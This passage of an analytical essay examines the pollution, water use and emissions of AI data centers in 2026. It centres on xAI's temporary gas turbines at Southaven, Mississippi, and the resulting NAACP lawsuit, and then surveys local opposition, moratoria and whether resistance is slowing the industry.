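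The forecast could be too low. By mid-2026, American developers were planning 189 gigawatts of gas power to supply data centers directly, nearly twice as much as six months earlier, according to figures cited in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). If they built all of it and ran it 60% of the time, it would emit roughly 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. They probably won't build it all, because gas turbines are scarce. The IEA found that only about a fifth of such projects had started clearing land or building, and it expects 15–27 gigawatts to be running by 2030.

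The companies' own climate targets are voluntary, so nobody can fine them for missing one, and the targets have not held emissions down. Google aims to halve its emissions between 2019 and 2030, but by 2024 they had risen 51%. Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but its emissions rose 23% between 2020 and 2024. Amazon aims to reach net zero by 2040, and its emissions rose by about a third in the five years to 2024. Since 2024, the largest technology companies have spent far more on data centers.

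In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centers consumed about 560 billion liters of water a year, including the water used to generate their electricity and make their chips. That is around 0.01% of the fresh water people withdraw. But according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*, a single large data center can use up to 5 million gallons a day, about as much as the homes of 60,000 Americans. Earthjustice is an environmental law group that sues data center developers. Its figure is for the sites that use the most water, but a data center that uses much less can still be a problem for a dry town.

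### The turbines at Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs a data center called Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its electricity comes from gas turbines about 1.5 kilometers away in Southaven, Mississippi. Connecting a large data center to the grid can take years, so xAI brought in turbines on trailers. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it needed no air permits for them, because they were mobile and each would stay less than 12 months. The site had 27 turbines by December, 57 by June 2026 and 69 by the end of July. Together, the 69 turbines could generate about 1.8 gigawatts, more than the largest nuclear reactor in the country.

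Only 14 of the 69 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to remove most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. These gases irritate the lungs and form fine particles that can kill people far downwind.

No instrument on the site continuously measures the turbines' emissions, and the two published estimates differ widely. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite data to estimate an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour after February 2026, about 19 times what the state's permit allows for the permanent plant that will replace the turbines. Qiang and colleagues added up what each turbine should emit and got about 216 kilograms an hour for April to July.

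The higher figure, 870 kilograms an hour, is hard to reconcile with tests of similar turbines elsewhere, which emitted less than 0.4 kilograms per megawatt-hour. Even running at full power all the time, the turbines without SCR would have had to emit more than twice that much per megawatt-hour to reach it. But Gauld and colleagues had multiplied their raw result, 489 kilograms an hour, by 1.78 because the method had underestimated emissions at seven power plants that have monitors. The raw result is still more than twice the lower estimate.

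The pollution is easy to detect from space. Between April and July, nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometers of the turbines was about 50% higher than in the two previous years. Qiang and colleagues compared 656 urban locations across the United States and found no rise as unusual in any year since 2020. About 116,000 people live in the area where pollution rose most. Two-thirds of them live on the Tennessee side of the state line, 76% are Black, and 27% live below the poverty line. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor is 25 kilometers away.

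Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, or closer to 18 if the satellite figure for emissions is right. Both estimates leave out childhood asthma and the soot that the turbines emit directly. Electricity from the regional grid does about as much harm per megawatt-hour once soot and sulfur dioxide are included, because some of it comes from coal. But the grid's pollution is spread over many places, while the worst of the turbines' nitrogen dioxide falls on a few neighborhoods.

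Mississippi had little reason of its own to require SCR, since only 18% of the estimated deaths occur there. On a new turbine used for 30 years, SCR prevents about $1.50 of harm for every dollar it costs, if officials count the harm in every state. If they count only Mississippi's share, the benefit falls to less than 30 cents. If they also count only one year of use, the longest a temporary turbine may stay, it falls to about 3 cents. In neighboring Tennessee, the permit for xAI's first Memphis data center requires SCR on 15 turbines of a model that xAI also uses in Southaven.

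The remedy would not be expensive for a company this size. At Qiang and colleagues' cost of about $14,000 per tonne removed, cutting the lower emissions estimate by 90% would cost roughly $24 million a year. That price is for new turbines that run for decades, so fitting SCR to these turbines for short-term use would cost more. Even several times $24 million a year would be small compared with the $20 billion the governor says xAI is investing in Mississippi, according to DeSoto County News.

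SCR doesn't remove carbon dioxide, though. The turbines appear to have averaged about 590 megawatts between April and July, which would mean nearly 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At $190 a tonne, those emissions would do over $500 million of damage, about ten times the $49 million that Qiang and colleagues attribute to the nitrogen oxides. But that damage is spread over the whole world, and the lawsuit against xAI is about the air in Southaven and Memphis.

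### What residents, regulators and courts did

Robert Tipton, a minister who leads the county branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, helped organize the opposition in Southaven. He has had an inflammatory lung disease for about 30 years. Neighbors also complained about the constant noise, and some brought a separate class action over lost sleep and falling property values, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

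The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens take polluters to court. It asked for pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, and in May it asked the judge to shut the turbines down until xAI had permits.

In June the Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to cut off power to AI that the military uses, the Mississippi Free Press reported. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, and the Pentagon's head of AI supported the request. Colossus 2 powers the AI model Grok, and in October xAI told an appeals court that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

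The state regulator, meanwhile, negotiated a timetable for removing the turbines. Under an order announced on July 30, xAI agreed to start in August and finish by July 2027. Rozier (2026) reported in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that the order let some stay up to five months past their original deadline. The turbines with SCR, which are the cleanest, lose their authorization first, at the end of 2026, while most of the others can stay until some time between March and July 2027. Qiang and colleagues calculate that the turbines still authorized in January will emit about 16% more per unit of capacity than those authorized in December.

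On October 19 Judge Debra Brown refused the Justice Department's request to end the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's Mississippi gas turbines, and on October 30 she refused a similar request from xAI. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's advice to xAI did not bind the court, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The rulings let the lawsuit continue but do not shut down any turbines. In November the regulator upheld its permits for the permanent plant after two days of testimony, according to The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*.

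The permanent plant's 41 turbines must all have SCR, so the air should become much cleaner once they replace the temporary ones. It isn't clear how much credit the residents deserve, because federal law already required these controls on a permanent plant, and the state had issued the permit a month before the NAACP sued. The temporary turbines were always supposed to be gone within a year. In the six and a half months between the lawsuit and the October 30 ruling, xAI more than doubled their number.

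### Blocked projects and moratoria

Elsewhere, residents have stopped data centers before they were built. The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs that sells reports on the political risks of data centers. According to its *Q1 2026*, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*.

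*Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that 833 groups in 49 states opposed data centers by the end of March, twice as many as before. In a poll covered by TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*, a majority did not want a data center nearby. People can hold that view and still use AI every day, so the poll is weak evidence of whether they want the whole industry to shrink.

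State politicians used to compete for data centers. Bernard (2026) reviewed state and federal bills in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* and found that the share offering or increasing incentives fell from 32% to 11% in a year. Moratorium bills appeared in 14 states early in 2026, with support from both parties, and Maine came within one vote of a statewide ban. New York then became the first state to pause new data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul announced a one-year moratorium in July, and by early December a stricter bill was on its way to her desk, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

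Local governments have moved faster. Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. In October, lawmakers proposed moratoria in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. Sundberg (2026) reported in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* that Washington state's governor backed tighter rules in December, but environmental justice groups want a moratorium.

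### Neighbors, workers and customers

Nearly all of this resistance came from people acting as neighbors, voters or electricity bill payers. Workers and customers mostly helped the industry grow.

| Role | What people did in 2026 | Where their influence comes from | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | Fought projects and sued xAI | Planning and pollution law | Little direct effect |
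| Voters | Pressed for moratoria | Elections | Little direct effect |
| Ratepayers | Objected to higher bills | Regulation of utilities | Little direct effect |
| Workers | Built and ran the sites | Skills that companies need | Removes most of it |
| Customers | Bought more AI | Money | Weakens it if machines do most of the buying |

Ratepayers have a financial motive to oppose data centers, separate from any concern about habitability. Utilities often build power plants and lines for a data center and pass part of the cost on to households. A company can avoid this objection by generating its own electricity, as xAI did, but then people living near the turbines have a new reason to object.

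Workers could slow a project by refusing to build it, but construction unions tend to support data centers, which can employ thousands of builders for a year or two but often only a hundred or so people afterward. Reeves defended xAI partly by saying it would bring thousands of jobs. If robots did the construction, workers would lose the power to stop it, but governors would also lose one of their best arguments for allowing it. Automation could therefore increase local opposition at first.

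Customers have shown little sign of limiting their use of AI. The IEA reports that the main AI companies' active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in a year. One important customer, the US military, opposed the residents of Southaven. Investors may have more influence than customers, because the companies can no longer pay for all their data centers themselves, but investors who pull out are usually worried about losing money rather than about pollution.

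The roles that slowed projects in 2026 therefore depend on law. A retired person in Memphis has the same right to sue under the Clean Air Act as someone who works at the data center. Those rights could disappear if a government wanted AI more than it wanted its citizens' support, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe. In the Southaven case, the Justice Department argued that it could veto such lawsuits. The court disagreed, but the government has taken its argument to an appeals court.

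### Slowed down or moved elsewhere

On one reading, people have already slowed the industry. Opponents blocked or delayed $198 billion of projects in six months. By comparison, the largest technology companies spent a little over $400 billion on everything they built or bought in 2025. Politicians changed their minds within about a year, much faster than Parliament acted on London's ordinary smoke, and while the industry's emissions were still small.

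The other interpretation is that the industry is growing too fast for its opponents to slow it much. In 2025 the IEA expected data centers to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. A year later, after much local opposition, it expected 950. The new forecast predates New York's moratorium, so it may come down, but the IEA puts much more emphasis on shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections than on protests. Capacity at the most advanced AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, which is faster than courts and legislatures usually act.

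Which reading is right depends largely on what happens to the blocked projects. Suppose opponents block 30% of planned capacity and developers build 80% of that somewhere else. The industry ends up only 6% smaller than planned, and most of the pollution from the blocked projects moves to places with less power to refuse it. If developers drop the projects instead, the industry ends up 30% smaller than planned. Readers can't tell these cases apart from Data Center Watch's headline totals, because the totals combine blocked projects with delayed ones. According to TechRadar, some developers have fought back and won.

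A good test would follow each blocked project for several years and record whether the same company added similar capacity elsewhere. It would also need to record how clean the new site was, because opposition that forces a company to install selective catalytic reduction (SCR) reduces pollution even if the data center still opens.

The success or failure of opposition to the AI industry today would not show how an AI-run economy would behave, because people still own the AI companies, work for them and buy what they sell. If opposition works now, it may be because companies still need people's votes, labor and money. Failure would be more informative, since people are unlikely to find it easier to restrain the industry after losing some of that influence.

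The turbines at Southaven will provide a small piece of evidence in 2027. The company that leases them to xAI depreciates them over 25 years, so it presumably expects to use them long after they leave Mississippi. The satellites that detected the pollution could show whether it reappears around another data center.
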